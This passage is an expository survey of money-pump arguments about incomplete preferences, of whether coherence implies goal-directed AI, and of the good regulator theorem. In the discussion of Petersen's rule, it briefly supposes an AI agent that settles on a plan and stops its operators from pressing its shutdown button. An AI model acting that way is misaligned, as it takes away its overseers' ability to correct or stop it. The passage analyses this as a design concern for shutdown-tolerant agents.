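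Gustafsson constructs a pump that is meant to compel one. Suppose the agent holds an apple and has a gap between apples and oranges that a few pence can't break. A trader makes four offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. keep the apple and pay 1p;
2. keep the apple and pay 2p;
3. swap the apple for an orange at no charge;
4. swap the apple for an orange and pay 1p.

An agent that refuses all four offers keeps its apple without paying. But suppose it follows a rule of precaution, which forbids refusing an offer when refusal might lead to something worse and can't lead to anything better. The argument works backward from the fourth offer, where the agent might choose either way. If it refuses the third offer, it might therefore end up paying for an orange it could have had for free, and it can't get anything it prefers to the free orange. So it would accept the third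 offer. The second offer is then a choice between the free orange and the apple less 2p. The agent has a preference gap between these, so it might again choose either. If it refuses the first offer, it might therefore end up paying 2p for the apple instead of 1p, and it can't get anything it prefers to the apple less 1p. So it accepts the first offer and pays a penny to keep the apple it already had.

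### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley responds with a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option the agent has already turned down. In Chang's example, an agent that has given up A refuses A-minus and keeps B. In the fruit example, an agent that has refused to pay 1p will not pay 2p, and one that has refused a free orange will not pay for one. An agent that follows the policy and foresees its own choices knows that refusing the first offer leads to a free apple or a free orange, so it refuses and pays nothing.

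The policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards. Suppose it has turned down A and now faces options D and E. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out D for being worse than A and leaving it with E, which is worse than D. By transitivity, E would then also be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw that both options would be worse than A would not have turned A down.

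In a reply on the forum where Thornley had posted the argument, Gustafsson identified the policy with what he calls in his book the *conservative approach*, under which an agent that adopts a plan follows it unless it prefers not to. He concedes in the book that if rationality required this approach, the argument for completeness would fail. But he sees no reason for the agent to follow it. When the agent is choosing between B and A-minus, A is no longer available. The agent doesn't prefer B to A-minus, and having once been able to get A is a sunk cost. He also observed that a wish to avoid money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because completing one's preferences avoids them too.

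*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* also singles out decision-tree separability as the critical assumption and questions it for agents with memory. Gustafsson replied that an agent may remember that A was available, but that this memory gives it no reason to reject A-minus.

Gustafsson's reply bears on whether rationality requires completeness, but the argument about AI depends on a prediction that any system with incomplete preferences is liable to follow dominated strategies. A system that follows Thornley's policy is a counterexample, even if it has no good reason for doing so. To restore the prediction, someone would have to argue that advanced systems will not follow such policies. Gustafsson comes closest to arguing this when he says he doesn't see why consequentialism would be less plausible for artificial agents than for others.

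Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, but his argument against cycles does not. That argument also covers cycles in which indifference replaces some of the strict preferences. For continuity, he finds only something close to a money pump, in which the trader collects a fixed fee in return for an arbitrarily small chance of having to give something up.

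### Petersen's theorems

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the idea behind Thornley's policy into a set of theorems. The agent's preferences may be incomplete and need not be transitive, but they must satisfy Kotaro Suzumura's weaker condition that no cycle of preferences and indifferences contains a strict preference.

The agent follows a rule called *dynamic strong maximality*. It discards every available plan that it likes less than another, and then any plan that it regards as equal to a discarded one. Among the plans that remain, it avoids any that was strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier stage. This last step only breaks ties, so the agent never has to choose against its preferences.

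Petersen distinguishes losses that preferences compel from losses that they merely allow, and proves the following:

- Even an agent that never looks ahead can't be compelled into a sure loss when nothing is uncertain, and it does not need the last step of the rule.
- An agent that picks its favourite plan afresh at every step never ends up with a dominated outcome. This extends to uncertain events, provided their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.
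- An agent that reasons backwards also avoids dominated outcomes, even without that proviso. Here the last step of the rule is essential, because backward reasoning with only the earlier steps can still lead to a dominated outcome.

The agent without foresight doesn't contradict Gustafsson's fruit example, because his pump works only on an agent that looks ahead and takes precautions against its own later choices. The agent without foresight compares its apple with an apple less a penny and refuses to pay. Petersen's rule also violates decision-tree separability, because it considers options that are no longer available. His theorems therefore show what an agent following the rule would do, but they don't answer Gustafsson's question about why it should.

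Another worry is that the rule might gradually complete the agent's preferences. Petersen likens the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. The mule is free to choose either, though once it sets off we can predict where it will end up. If options appear that the agent had not considered, the rule can sometimes force a choice between things that the agent can't compare. Petersen proves a limit on this for options that fall into groups, where the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. If the agent's preferences are transitive and there are no chance events, its choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups.

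John Wentworth objected in the comments on Petersen's post that the agent's freedom at the start may not matter, because an agent with Petersen's rule would pick a plan and from then on act as though its preferences were complete. That would be a problem for Thornley, who hopes to use preferential gaps to design AI systems that don't resist being switched off. The agent might settle on a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen replied that the plans acceptable at the start show where the agent has no strict preference. Both can be right, because the gap exists before the agent chooses a plan but isn't enough to secure the behavior an engineer wants afterwards.

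### An incentive to fill the gaps

Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) argues that a system with gaps in its preferences does worse than it could by its own standards. In their example, John and David share a pizza and exchange it for another only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. So they refuse to exchange mushroom for anchovy, or anchovy for pepperoni, even when making both exchanges would get them a pizza they both prefer to mushroom.

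They can sign a contract in advance. John gives up his veto over exchanging mushroom for anchovy with some probability, and David gives up his veto over exchanging anchovy for pepperoni with another. They choose the probabilities so that anchovy comes up as often as before. For example, if the contract turns ten mushroom nights in a hundred into anchovy nights, and ten anchovy nights into pepperoni nights, they get ten more nights of pepperoni and ten fewer of mushroom. The contract also fills in the missing preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that such gaps are unstable, because the system has an incentive to remove them.

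In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley pointed out that the argument covers only one way of choosing, in which either subagent can veto a trade and neither looks ahead. If they did look ahead, they would accept anchovy whenever they could see that pepperoni was coming next, and they would not need the contract. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their subagents look ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. They suggest that this could describe a short-sighted system whose preferences a designer or a training process has optimized.

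Even a far-sighted designer would not always gain by filling gaps in the agent's preferences. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to pick A or B. Half the time, picking B leads to an improved version of A, and the other half, picking A leads to an improved version of B. An agent with a fixed preference misses the improvement half the time, and so does one that tosses a coin. To gain by giving the agent a preference, the designer has to know which opportunities are more common.

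This argument depends on optimization much more than the others do. It starts with two parties that already have utility functions, and it requires that they, or something that shapes them, choose a contract for its expected results. If the two parties just kept using their vetoes, the pair's preferences would still have gaps.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The examples require different things of the agent:

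| Trades | Foresight | How the agent chooses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three contract swaps at $20 each | None | Accepts any swap it prefers | Certain |
| Pay $20 first, or face two free swaps | Full | Considers only the options still open | Certain |
| Egg for album, then album for egg less a dollar | None needed | May choose either side of a gap | Possible |
| Four offers of fruit | Full | Considers only the options still open, and takes precautions | Certain |

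Money-pump arguments also all need someone to offer the trades. Gustafsson needs such a trader only to be possible, since he wants to show that the preferences are irrational. A prediction about AI systems requires either that the trades be common enough for the losses to matter or that something else remove the systems vulnerable to them. Tarsney's doubts about whether optimization would eliminate such agents apply here.

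The agent must also care about the loss. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers X to Y would give up at least some small amount to get X. He also has to stop the agent from treating "A-minus when I could have had A" as a separate outcome that it would rather avoid. If agents could draw such distinctions without limit, any sequence of choices would be compatible with the axioms. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. He argues that caring about having been pumped, for its own sake, is irrational. This restricts what an agent may want, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has no such restriction.

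Of these assumptions, decision-tree separability comes closest to goal-directedness, because it requires the agent's choices to depend on the outcomes it can still reach and not on its past. The argument for completeness depends on this assumption, as Thornley's policy shows. But a system can satisfy it without having a goal. The phone kiosk does, because it has no memory and so its past swaps can't affect its next one. Foresight is a stronger requirement, since the agent has to predict its own choices, but the simplest money pump works only on an agent without foresight.

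An agent may pursue several things that it can't always weigh against one another, so having a goal doesn't require complete preferences, though the two are easy to confuse. Dropping completeness also weakens the result less than one might expect. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, removes it from a related set of axioms and still derives a set of expected utilities instead of one. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argue for revising decision theory so that it gives such agents advice.

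An agent can also be coherent without having a goal, as a device that picks among its options at random shows. If we describe the device as having a gap between every two options, it never follows a dominated strategy, because it doesn't prefer anything to anything else. If we describe it as indifferent between all of them, it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with a utility function that gives every outcome the same number. Shah concludes that coherence theorems can't establish a danger from AI by themselves, because someone must first argue that the AI will be goal-directed.

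## Does having a utility function make a system goal-directed?

Even if the money-pump arguments worked and we could represent every advanced AI system as maximizing expected utility, it wouldn't follow that these systems pursue goals. Rohin Shah argued this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) by constructing, for any behaviour, a utility function that it maximizes.

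### A utility function for any policy

Shah defines a utility function for any policy that picks one definite action after every possible *history*, the full record of what the system has observed and done so far. At each step, the function assigns 1 if the system takes the action the policy picks, and 0 otherwise. Following the policy scores 1 at every step, the maximum possible, so the policy maximizes this function.

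The construction can fail if the system can break down. Suppose a robot scores 1 for each twitch, but its motor burns out after three twitches unless the robot pauses to let it cool. If one pause allows a hundred more twitches, pausing loses 1 and gains 100, so a robot that never pauses is not maximizing its total score. We can fix this by scoring complete histories instead, giving a history 1 if every action in it matches the policy and 0 otherwise. This also works in a random environment, because every history that the policy can produce scores 1.

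Shah's examples are a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated table of actions. All three maximize expected utility, but none is goal-directed in the intuitive sense, which Shah deliberately leaves informal. Such systems could also be intelligent. For example, the twitching robot could contain a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on its movements.

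The usual worries about maximizers, such as the fear that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe, concern a much narrower class of utility functions. If the error is assigning 1 instead of 0 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, the result is a stubbed toe. Shah also points out that Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals assumes that a system has goals, so it can't be used to show that it does.

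*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves a related theorem in which an observer chooses the system's beliefs as well as its goal. The goal is to maximize the probability that an event called success happens at least once. The observer can assume that the system believes in any environment, however unlike the real one. A policy is then uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and believed environment if and only if it is deterministic.

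For any deterministic policy, the observer can imagine a world in which the first deviation from it makes success impossible, so that the policy is the only optimal one. A policy that randomizes can't be the only optimum, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that are all optimal if the mixture is. McGregor and colleagues call this a no-go theorem of sorts. Checking whether a system's behaviour is optimal for something can't pick out the agents, because every deterministic system passes.

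### Equal rewards

There is an even simpler way to make the twitching robot optimal, which is to give every state the same reward. If the reward is 1 at each step and the discount rate is 0.9, every policy collects a total of 10, so every policy is optimal. (This assumes that all runs last equally long. If shutdown ended the payments, a robot would do better by staying on.)

Neither construction explains behaviour. A constant reward fits the twitching robot, but it also fits every other robot, so it predicts nothing. Shah's function fits only one pattern of behaviour, but we have to know the whole pattern before we can write the function down.

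Anyone who wants to predict behaviour therefore has to exclude the constant function separately, as Tarsney does by assumption.

### What is left of the theorems

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem remains true, and its axioms still exclude some preferences. Levine states it for any finite set of outcomes and gives complete trajectories as an example of outcomes. Suppose a robot prefers trajectory X to trajectory Y, but prefers an even lottery between Y and Z to an even lottery between X and Z. These preferences violate the independence axiom, whatever the trajectories are.

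But watching the robot's behaviour could never reveal a violation. By the second choice, the robot has a different past, so the possible outcomes are different histories. In any given environment, a policy is a single choice from the available lotteries over histories, and a single choice can't conflict with itself. With unrestricted outcomes, the theorem therefore rules out some combinations of preferences but no fixed pattern of behaviour.

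Richard Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) says the problem arises because the axioms constrain a system's preferences at one moment, most of them about hypothetical choices, whereas the argument about AI concerns observed behaviour over time. Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. A utility function over whole histories can account for this, since the traveller may like round trips. But if outcomes are momentary states, the traveller has paid $150 to end up where they started, and no utility function that values money and location would recommend that over staying put.

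### Restricting utility to states or resources

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* works out how much restricting utility to states can achieve. Its environment is deterministic, and utility depends only on the state at a fixed final time. Suppose a policy ends in the dock from one starting point and at shelf A from another, though both places were reachable from both. If the policy is optimal, the dock and shelf A must have the same value, because the policy ends at each when it could have reached the other. If a chain of such pairs connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only when they all have the same value. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some unequal values.

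For example, suppose a robot starts at the dock, shelf A or shelf B, and can stay there or move once to either of the other two. A policy assigns a destination to each starting place, so there are 27 policies.

| Utility function | Policies that can be optimal |
|---|---|
| Any values for the final places, including equal ones | 27 |
| Values that are not all equal | 21 |
| Three different values | 3 |
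| Unequal values, plus any rewards for individual moves | 27 |

The second row excludes the six policies under which the robot ends in a different place from each start, including the policy of always staying put. The third row leaves only the policies under which the robot always goes to the same place. The last row shows that the restriction stops working once we can also reward moves.

The theorem also extends to nearly optimal policies. If the robot that stays put always scores within half a point of the best attainable score, then any two places differ in value by at most half a point.

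If utility is defined over a fixed list of outcomes, coherence again rules out some behavior, but it still doesn't separate goal-directed systems from others. A robot on a rail that always leads to the dock passes the coherence test, while a robot that stays put to save its battery fails because the listed outcomes don't include the battery's charge.

The restriction also depends on what counts as a state. Ngo notes that the traveller never returns to the same state, because they come back older and with new memories. If the warehouse robot keeps a log of its moves and the log is part of the final state, every history ends in a different state and Shah's construction works again. We could count only the features that people care about, but the coherence theorems don't require a system to ignore the rest.

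Even then, the restriction would exclude some ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read a book every year for a thousand years, and nobody could tell from a snapshot of the world whether that had happened. Ngo concludes that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict real behaviour and use Shah's informal, openly subjective notion of goal-directedness instead. In a later note, Ngo doubts the essay's definitions of coherence but stands by its overall argument.

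Another option is to limit utility to resources such as money or energy. A critic in the comments on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* asked why we should expect an AI system's utility function to be over resources. The post's author replied that people will train systems to use resources efficiently because they care about those resources and can measure them, but now prefers to argue that a system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as if it maximized a utility function over things far away in space or time. The critic objected that, for any system, we can choose a utility function that ranks its actual distant effects highest. To prevent this, we have to decide which features of the distant world count before we look at what the system does.

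### Requiring a simple utility function

Shah's utility function for the random table has to contain the whole table. As with Yudkowsky's coin tosses, we could count a utility function as a goal only if it is simpler than the behaviour it explains. Shah expects that a system maximizing an explicitly represented utility function will usually be goal-directed, partly because such a function would have to be fairly simple.

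Suppose a robot on a floor of 10,000 squares can move in one of four directions from each square. Listing its move for every square takes 20,000 bits. If it always takes the shortest route to its dock, an observer who already has the floor plan can describe the same moves with a utility function, using about 14 bits to specify the dock's square plus a short rule for finding routes and settling ties. If the moves in the list were random, a utility function would almost certainly not shorten the description. It also wouldn't help with a robot that always moves left, because "always move left" is already a short description.

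The function must be simple, but it must also exclude most alternative behaviour, since every policy maximizes a constant function and no function is simpler. As with algorithmic entropy, the length of the description depends on the language used, and commenters on the toy theorem disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that description lengths in any two universal programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, and that mostly the same goals will be natural in all the languages a physical system could use. Another replied that the fixed number can be large enough to change the comparison. In the warehouse example, a difference of 50,000 bits could easily outweigh the saving.

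### Requiring predictions about new situations

We can also ask whether a utility function inferred from some situations predicts what the system does in others. Recall the two robots with the same policy, one of which compares scores while the other follows a rail to shelf A. Suppose the owner moves shelf A across the hall and updates the floor plan. A utility function that favours shelf A predicts that each robot will change its route. The robot that compares scores changes its route, but the other follows its rail to an empty patch of floor.

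This proposal needs a list of the new situations that count and a rule for extending the utility function to them. Shah's function doesn't provide such a rule, because someone who has seen only part of the policy doesn't know which actions to score as 1 in the remaining situations. The utility function should also predict better than a mechanical description, or the robot that always moves left would qualify as goal-directed.

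McGregor and colleagues say that their framework lacks a comparison of this kind. Their work draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as though it had beliefs and desires. Dennett held that the stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. The framework determines which beliefs and goals are consistent with a policy, but not which of them explain it best.

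Some researchers suspect that the answer involves limits on what a system can remember or compute. Such limits can change the theorem. Suppose a robot without memory passes two identical junctions. Turning at the first always fails, turning at the second always succeeds, and going straight at both succeeds a quarter of the time. If the robot always turns, it never succeeds, and if it never turns, it succeeds a quarter of the time. If it turns with probability one third at each junction, it succeeds a third of the time, which is the best it can do. So the only optimal policy without memory can be a random one.

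### Coherence as a pressure

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, looks for this connection in the probabilities of different behaviours, since coherence can make some more likely without making any impossible.

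Grace also argues that coherence depends on a system's actual preferences and beliefs, which an observer can't establish just by finding a utility function that fits its behaviour. In one example, an assistant bot buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades for $2 to add morning classes, and then saves $1 by giving up everything except evening sessions. Some utility function recommends this sequence, but suppose the bot's internal mechanism just favours better memberships and more money, and weighs them inconsistently. The bot is then paying $6 for something no better than what it had for $5, so it has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and it may lose out to competitors that don't waste money.

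Grace expects such changes to produce a less conflicted version of the same system. A creature that values a red ball at anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting to ride a dolphin. It would then pursue balls more effectively because it would waste less effort working against itself. Few systems would turn into the twitching robot this way.

Shah's construction doesn't refute this argument, because Grace doesn't claim that coherence logically requires goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also grants that it doesn't. Grace's argument starts with a system that already has something like preferences, and some way for the system or its makers to notice and repair conflicts between them. Grace says that the arguments don't obviously apply to a system without preferences, and that nobody knows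 how strong the pressure is. Humans, for instance, are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. The toy theorem, by contrast, is about the coherence of preferences that behaviour reveals, so it and Grace's argument are partly about different properties.

Adam Bales's 2023 analysis gives reasons to think the pressure to behave like an expected-utility maximizer is limited. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Bales argues that such behavior can have drawbacks and brings few benefits. A swindler can still lie to a perfectly coherent agent, and companies survive even though their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Coherence also takes computation. The same paper cites a result by Camara that an agent can satisfy the axioms in a reasonable time for certain simple classes of utility function, but not for a large class of others.

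Levine is more sympathetic to selection, and suggests that competition may favour agents that we can model well as maximizing an objective. Reinforcement learning creates this pressure more directly. If a robot's reward depends on deliveries, training will tend to discourage it from driving in circles, even though driving in circles maximizes some utility function over histories. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed systems, but it depends on how people train them, which the coherence theorems don't address.

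### Is there a theorem about goal-directedness?

Recent work still treats goal-directedness as separate from having a utility function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as a drive to pursue goals and a capacity for preferences about the environment. By its account, a chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning, while a language model trained only to imitate the distribution of human text is not, though further training usually makes it goal-directed. The paper also says a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of what it values. Having such a state can't be sufficient, since a robot could also use one to store a list of twitches. In 2026, Levine's list of what mathematics should provide still included definitions of "goal" and "belief" precise enough to use in measuring an AI system.

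The theorems in this debate don't rely on a definition that separates goal-directed systems from others. The toy theorem assumes only optimality and a restriction on the utility function, and McGregor and colleagues' formal notion of a goal applies to every deterministic policy. But a proof that coherent systems are goal-directed would need such a definition, because otherwise its conclusion would have no exact meaning. The definition would have to exclude the twitching robot, and the proof would need a premise that also excludes it, because the robot is coherent by the standard of the existing theorems. Nobody in this exchange has given such a proof.

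## What does the good regulator theorem assume about the regulator?

The good regulator theorem starts from how well a system controls something else, whereas the coherence theorems start from what a system prefers. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that any regulator that is both successful and simple must model the system it regulates. They said this applies to the brain, which must therefore model its environment. People still accept the title's claim as stated. For example, *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem tells us anything about consciousness but accepts without reservation that regulation requires an internal model.

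### The theorem

The theorem has three variables. *S* is the state of the system, *R* is the regulator's action, and *Z* is the outcome, which depends only on *S* and *R*. At an airport, *S* might include the positions of the aircraft, *R* is what happens in the control tower, and *Z* is what happens at the airport as a result. *S* is random, with fixed probabilities. The regulator is a policy that gives the probability of each action in each state.

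Conant and Ashby first define good regulation by a goal. A hunter shoots at a passing pheasant, and regulation succeeds if the shot hits the bird whatever the wind and the angle. But they then set the goal aside. For the theorem, a regulator is optimal if no other regulator gives the outcome a lower entropy, which is

H(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Entropy is zero if one outcome is certain and about 1.58 bits if three are equally likely. Conant and Ashby chose it partly because it also works for outcomes that we can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

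The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator picks its action by a fixed rule, a function from states to actions. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes.
2. Move some probability to the action whose outcome is more common overall. The distribution of outcomes becomes more uneven, which lowers its entropy.
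3. An optimal regulator's entropy can't go any lower, so in each state all the actions it ever takes must lead to the same outcome.
4. The regulator can therefore settle on one of those actions in each state without affecting the outcome. This leaves an optimal regulator with no randomness, which Conant and Ashby regard as the simplest kind.

Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators may be just as successful, and call them unnecessarily complex. The word "every" in their title is therefore too strong.

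### Two worlds with three states

Suppose the system has three equally likely states, 0, 1 and 2, and the regulator sees the state and then picks 0, 1 or 2. In the first world, the outcome is the remainder when the sum of the state and the regulator's number is divided by 3. In the second, the outcome is the regulator's number, whatever the state.

| Regulator | Actions in states 0, 1, 2 | Entropy in the first world | Entropy in the second world |
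|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the state | 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Cancels the state and adds 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Copies the state | 0, 1, 2 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Ignores the state | 0, 0, 0 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Cancels the state, except for a coin toss in state 0 | 0 or 1, 2, 1 | 0.65 | 1.46 |

In the first world, a regulator has to track the state to do well. An optimal one takes a different action in each state, so anyone who sees the action can work out the state. But even this regulator doesn't contain a world model in the sense of information that predicts how the environment would respond to actions. It would do equally well in a world where every action it avoids led to outcome 1, so no one can tell from its behaviour what those actions would do.

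In the second world, the best regulators ignore the state, and the one that copies it does as badly as possible. The theorem still holds, because a constant output is a function of the state. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* gives a similar example, in which a golf green slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. A putter that always points at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator and, by the theorem's standard, a model of where the hole is. The abstract of the 1970 paper describes the regulator as "isomorphic" to the system, which normally means that different states have different counterparts, but the proof doesn't establish this.

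A regulator can also "regulate" in the theorem's sense without producing the outcome its owner wants. The regulator in the second row of the table always produces outcome 1 in the first world, so the entropy of the outcome is zero. If the owner wants outcome 0, the regulator fails every time, but the entropy is still zero.

The demand for simplicity makes the regulator deterministic, even if its entropy isn't low. In the first world, the regulator that tosses a coin in state 0 has an entropy of 0.65 bits. Always picking 0 there would lower the entropy to 0, and always picking 1 would raise it to 0.92. A mixture of two distributions has at least the average of their entropies, so at least one of the two replacements is no worse than the coin. We can remove the randomness from every state in this way. So for any ceiling on entropy, if some regulator stays below it, a deterministic one does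 too. The simplest regulators under the ceiling are then deterministic, provided that "simplest" means free of randomness. The third step of the proof, that the state determines the outcome, needs optimality, but the theorem's conclusion needs only the demand for simplicity and the property of mixtures used here.

### Is minimizing entropy a kind of optimization?

The theorem assumes the regulator is optimal in that it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, rather than maximizing reward. Like other optimal policies, the regulator doesn't need to search or plan. For example, if one dial represents the state and a second is geared to turn back as far as the first turns forward, the second cancels the state perfectly.

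Minimizing entropy is also close to the definition of optimization as narrowing the range of possible states, and neither depends on whether anyone wants the states that remain. Thobani reports a reviewer's suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought confining the outcome was the hard part and where to confine it was a matter of choice. This is true in the first world, where a regulator that cancels the state can reach any outcome by adding a constant to its actions.

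Elsewhere, the two aims can conflict. Suppose a cellar stays at exactly 8 degrees with the heating off and varies between 19 and 21 degrees with it on. A thermostat that minimizes entropy leaves the heating off, although the people in the cellar would rather have it on.

A commenter on the forum post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) objected that nobody would call achieving low entropy "regulation", because low entropy doesn't specify where the outcome should be. The post's author replied that low entropy is often necessary for achieving a goal, though not sufficient. A thermostat could achieve an average of 25 degrees by making every temperature from −25 to 75 equally likely, but a better one would keep the temperature in a narrow range around 25.

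### When the regulator can't see the state

Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that the regulator sees the state itself. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) objects that under this assumption, even a regulator that just copies its input counts as a model. In his first revision, the regulator receives an observation that may only partly reveal the state, and it maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy.

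The optimal actions then depend only on the *posterior*, the probability of each state given the observation, so two observations with the same posterior have the same optimal actions. If the regulator varies its action only when that improves regulation, the action it takes also depends only on the posterior.

Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also holds for minimum entropy. With expected utility, the regulator can deal with each observation separately, but entropy depends on the outcomes of all observations taken together. In the first world, for example, steering to outcome 0 in one state doesn't help much if the regulator steers to outcome 2 in another.

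*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves that the result holds. If the regulator randomizes between two actions, the distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the distributions it would get by always taking one action or always taking the other. Unless those two distributions are the same, at least one has lower entropy than the mixture. The same argument applies to a regulator that takes different actions after two observations with the same posterior. The proof allows chance to affect the outcome. It also drops Conant and Ashby's simplifying assumption, false in the first world, that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes.

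Both results concern only the regulator's inputs and outputs. The regulator behaves as if it calculated the posterior and then chose an action, but it could produce the same actions by looking up each observation in a table.

### When the regulator has to remember

Wentworth's main revision does reach inside the regulator. It now receives information in two stages and must store what it needs from the first until the second arrives. The second stage tells it which decision problem it faces. Wentworth assumes that

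- the regulator maximizes expected utility;
- it stores as little information as it can without doing worse;
- for any two first-stage observations with different posteriors, there is some second-stage message after which the best action differs.

The conclusion is that the regulator stores the same information after two observations if and only if their posteriors are the same.

Suppose the warehouse robot notices one sign in the evening and learns only at closing time whether the dock is worth 2 points or 3. Shelf A is still worth 5 and a night in the corridor is worth 0.

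| Evening sign | Chance that the door jams | Best choice if the dock is worth 2 | Best choice if the dock is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge moves freely | 20% | Shelf A | Shelf A |
| Hinge is stiff | 50% | Shelf A | Dock |
| Frost is forecast | 50% | Shelf A | Dock |
| Ice is on the door | 80% | Dock | Dock |

The proof follows the rows of the table. The stiff hinge and the frost call for the same choices, so a robot that stores as little as possible doesn't record which of them it noticed. Any other pair of signs calls for different choices in at least one case, so the robot must remember which of the two it noticed. It therefore needs three memory states, one for each probability. If the dock were always worth 2, two memory states would be enough, because the robot would make the same choice at a 20 per cent chance as at 50 per cent.

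(Wentworth assumes that the best strategy is unique, but this mainly shortens the proof.)

The result depends on optimality more than the original theorem did. A robot whose memory doesn't distinguish a 20 per cent chance from a 50 per cent chance, and which tries for shelf A in both cases, loses an average of only half a point on nights when the chance is 50 per cent and the dock is worth 3. If the owner tolerates a regret of half a point, two memory states are enough. Later theorems replace the assumption of perfect play with a limit on regret, which makes them more useful for real systems.

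The theorem assumes that the regulator plays perfectly and uses the smallest possible memory. Training guarantees neither, so a commenter on Wentworth's post went too far in taking the result as close to a proof that neural networks trained on complex tasks will build and use models of their surroundings. The theorem also doesn't specify how the regulator uses its memory. The robot needs only a table with three memory states and two dock values, so the proof requires neither search nor planning. It does require a utility function as an input.

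*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* argues that all such theorems follow from a more basic fact, that the posterior is the smallest summary of an observation that keeps all its information about the outcome. The post adds that a system can maximize utility with less information than this, because if it can estimate how much utility each policy would yield, it doesn't also need to predict the outcomes.

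### Beliefs attributed by an observer

Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that perform tasks with no apparent model. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) change what it means to have a model so that a theorem covering every good regulator is consistent with these machines.

In their setting, an agent and its environment each have a state. At every step, the agent's state determines its action, the environment responds by changing state and sending a sensor reading, and the reading changes the agent's state. An observer chooses a *good set* of pairs, each consisting of an agent state and an environment state. The agent is a good regulator if there is a *regulating set* of pairs that

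- contains at least one pair;
- is closed, so that once the combined system is in the set it never leaves;
- lies entirely within the good set.

Suppose a room can be cool, warm or hot. At each step it gets one level warmer if the heater is on and one level cooler if the heater is off, but never colder than cool. The thermostat then reads the temperature and turns the heater on if the room is cool and off otherwise. The observer counts every pair of heater setting and room temperature as good unless the room is hot. If the heater starts on in a cool room, the system alternates between "on, cool" and "off, warm", and these two pairs form a regulating set.

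The observer can now treat the thermostat's state as a belief that the room is in one of the conditions the regulating set pairs with that state. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is cool, and when the heater is off, that the room is warm. After each action and reading, the new belief must include every condition that the old belief and the evidence leave open. It may also include conditions that they rule out, which amounts to forgetting.

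Theorem 3.4 shows that, for a given good set and candidate regulating set, the agent is a good regulator exactly when it is one from its own point of view. The latter means that its beliefs update consistently, at least one of its states has a nonempty belief, and everything it believes possible is good. The proof matches these conditions to the three in the definition of a regulating set.

An observer could instead choose a larger regulating set by adding the pair "off, cool" to the first one. This also works, because the thermostat then turns the heater on and rejoins the cycle. With the larger set, a thermostat whose heater is off is interpreted as believing that the room is warm or cool, rather than that it is warm. Nothing in the thermostat determines which interpretation is correct. Virgo and colleagues accept this and describe their theory as one of *as-if agency*, in which the observer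 decides what to treat as the agent, what its goal is and how it achieves that goal. They suggest that scoring these choices, or considering all of them at once, could reduce the observer's role.

The theorem also covers a doorstop, which has only one state. The belief attributed to it therefore never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. They contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Machines that seem to have no model can fall anywhere between the two.

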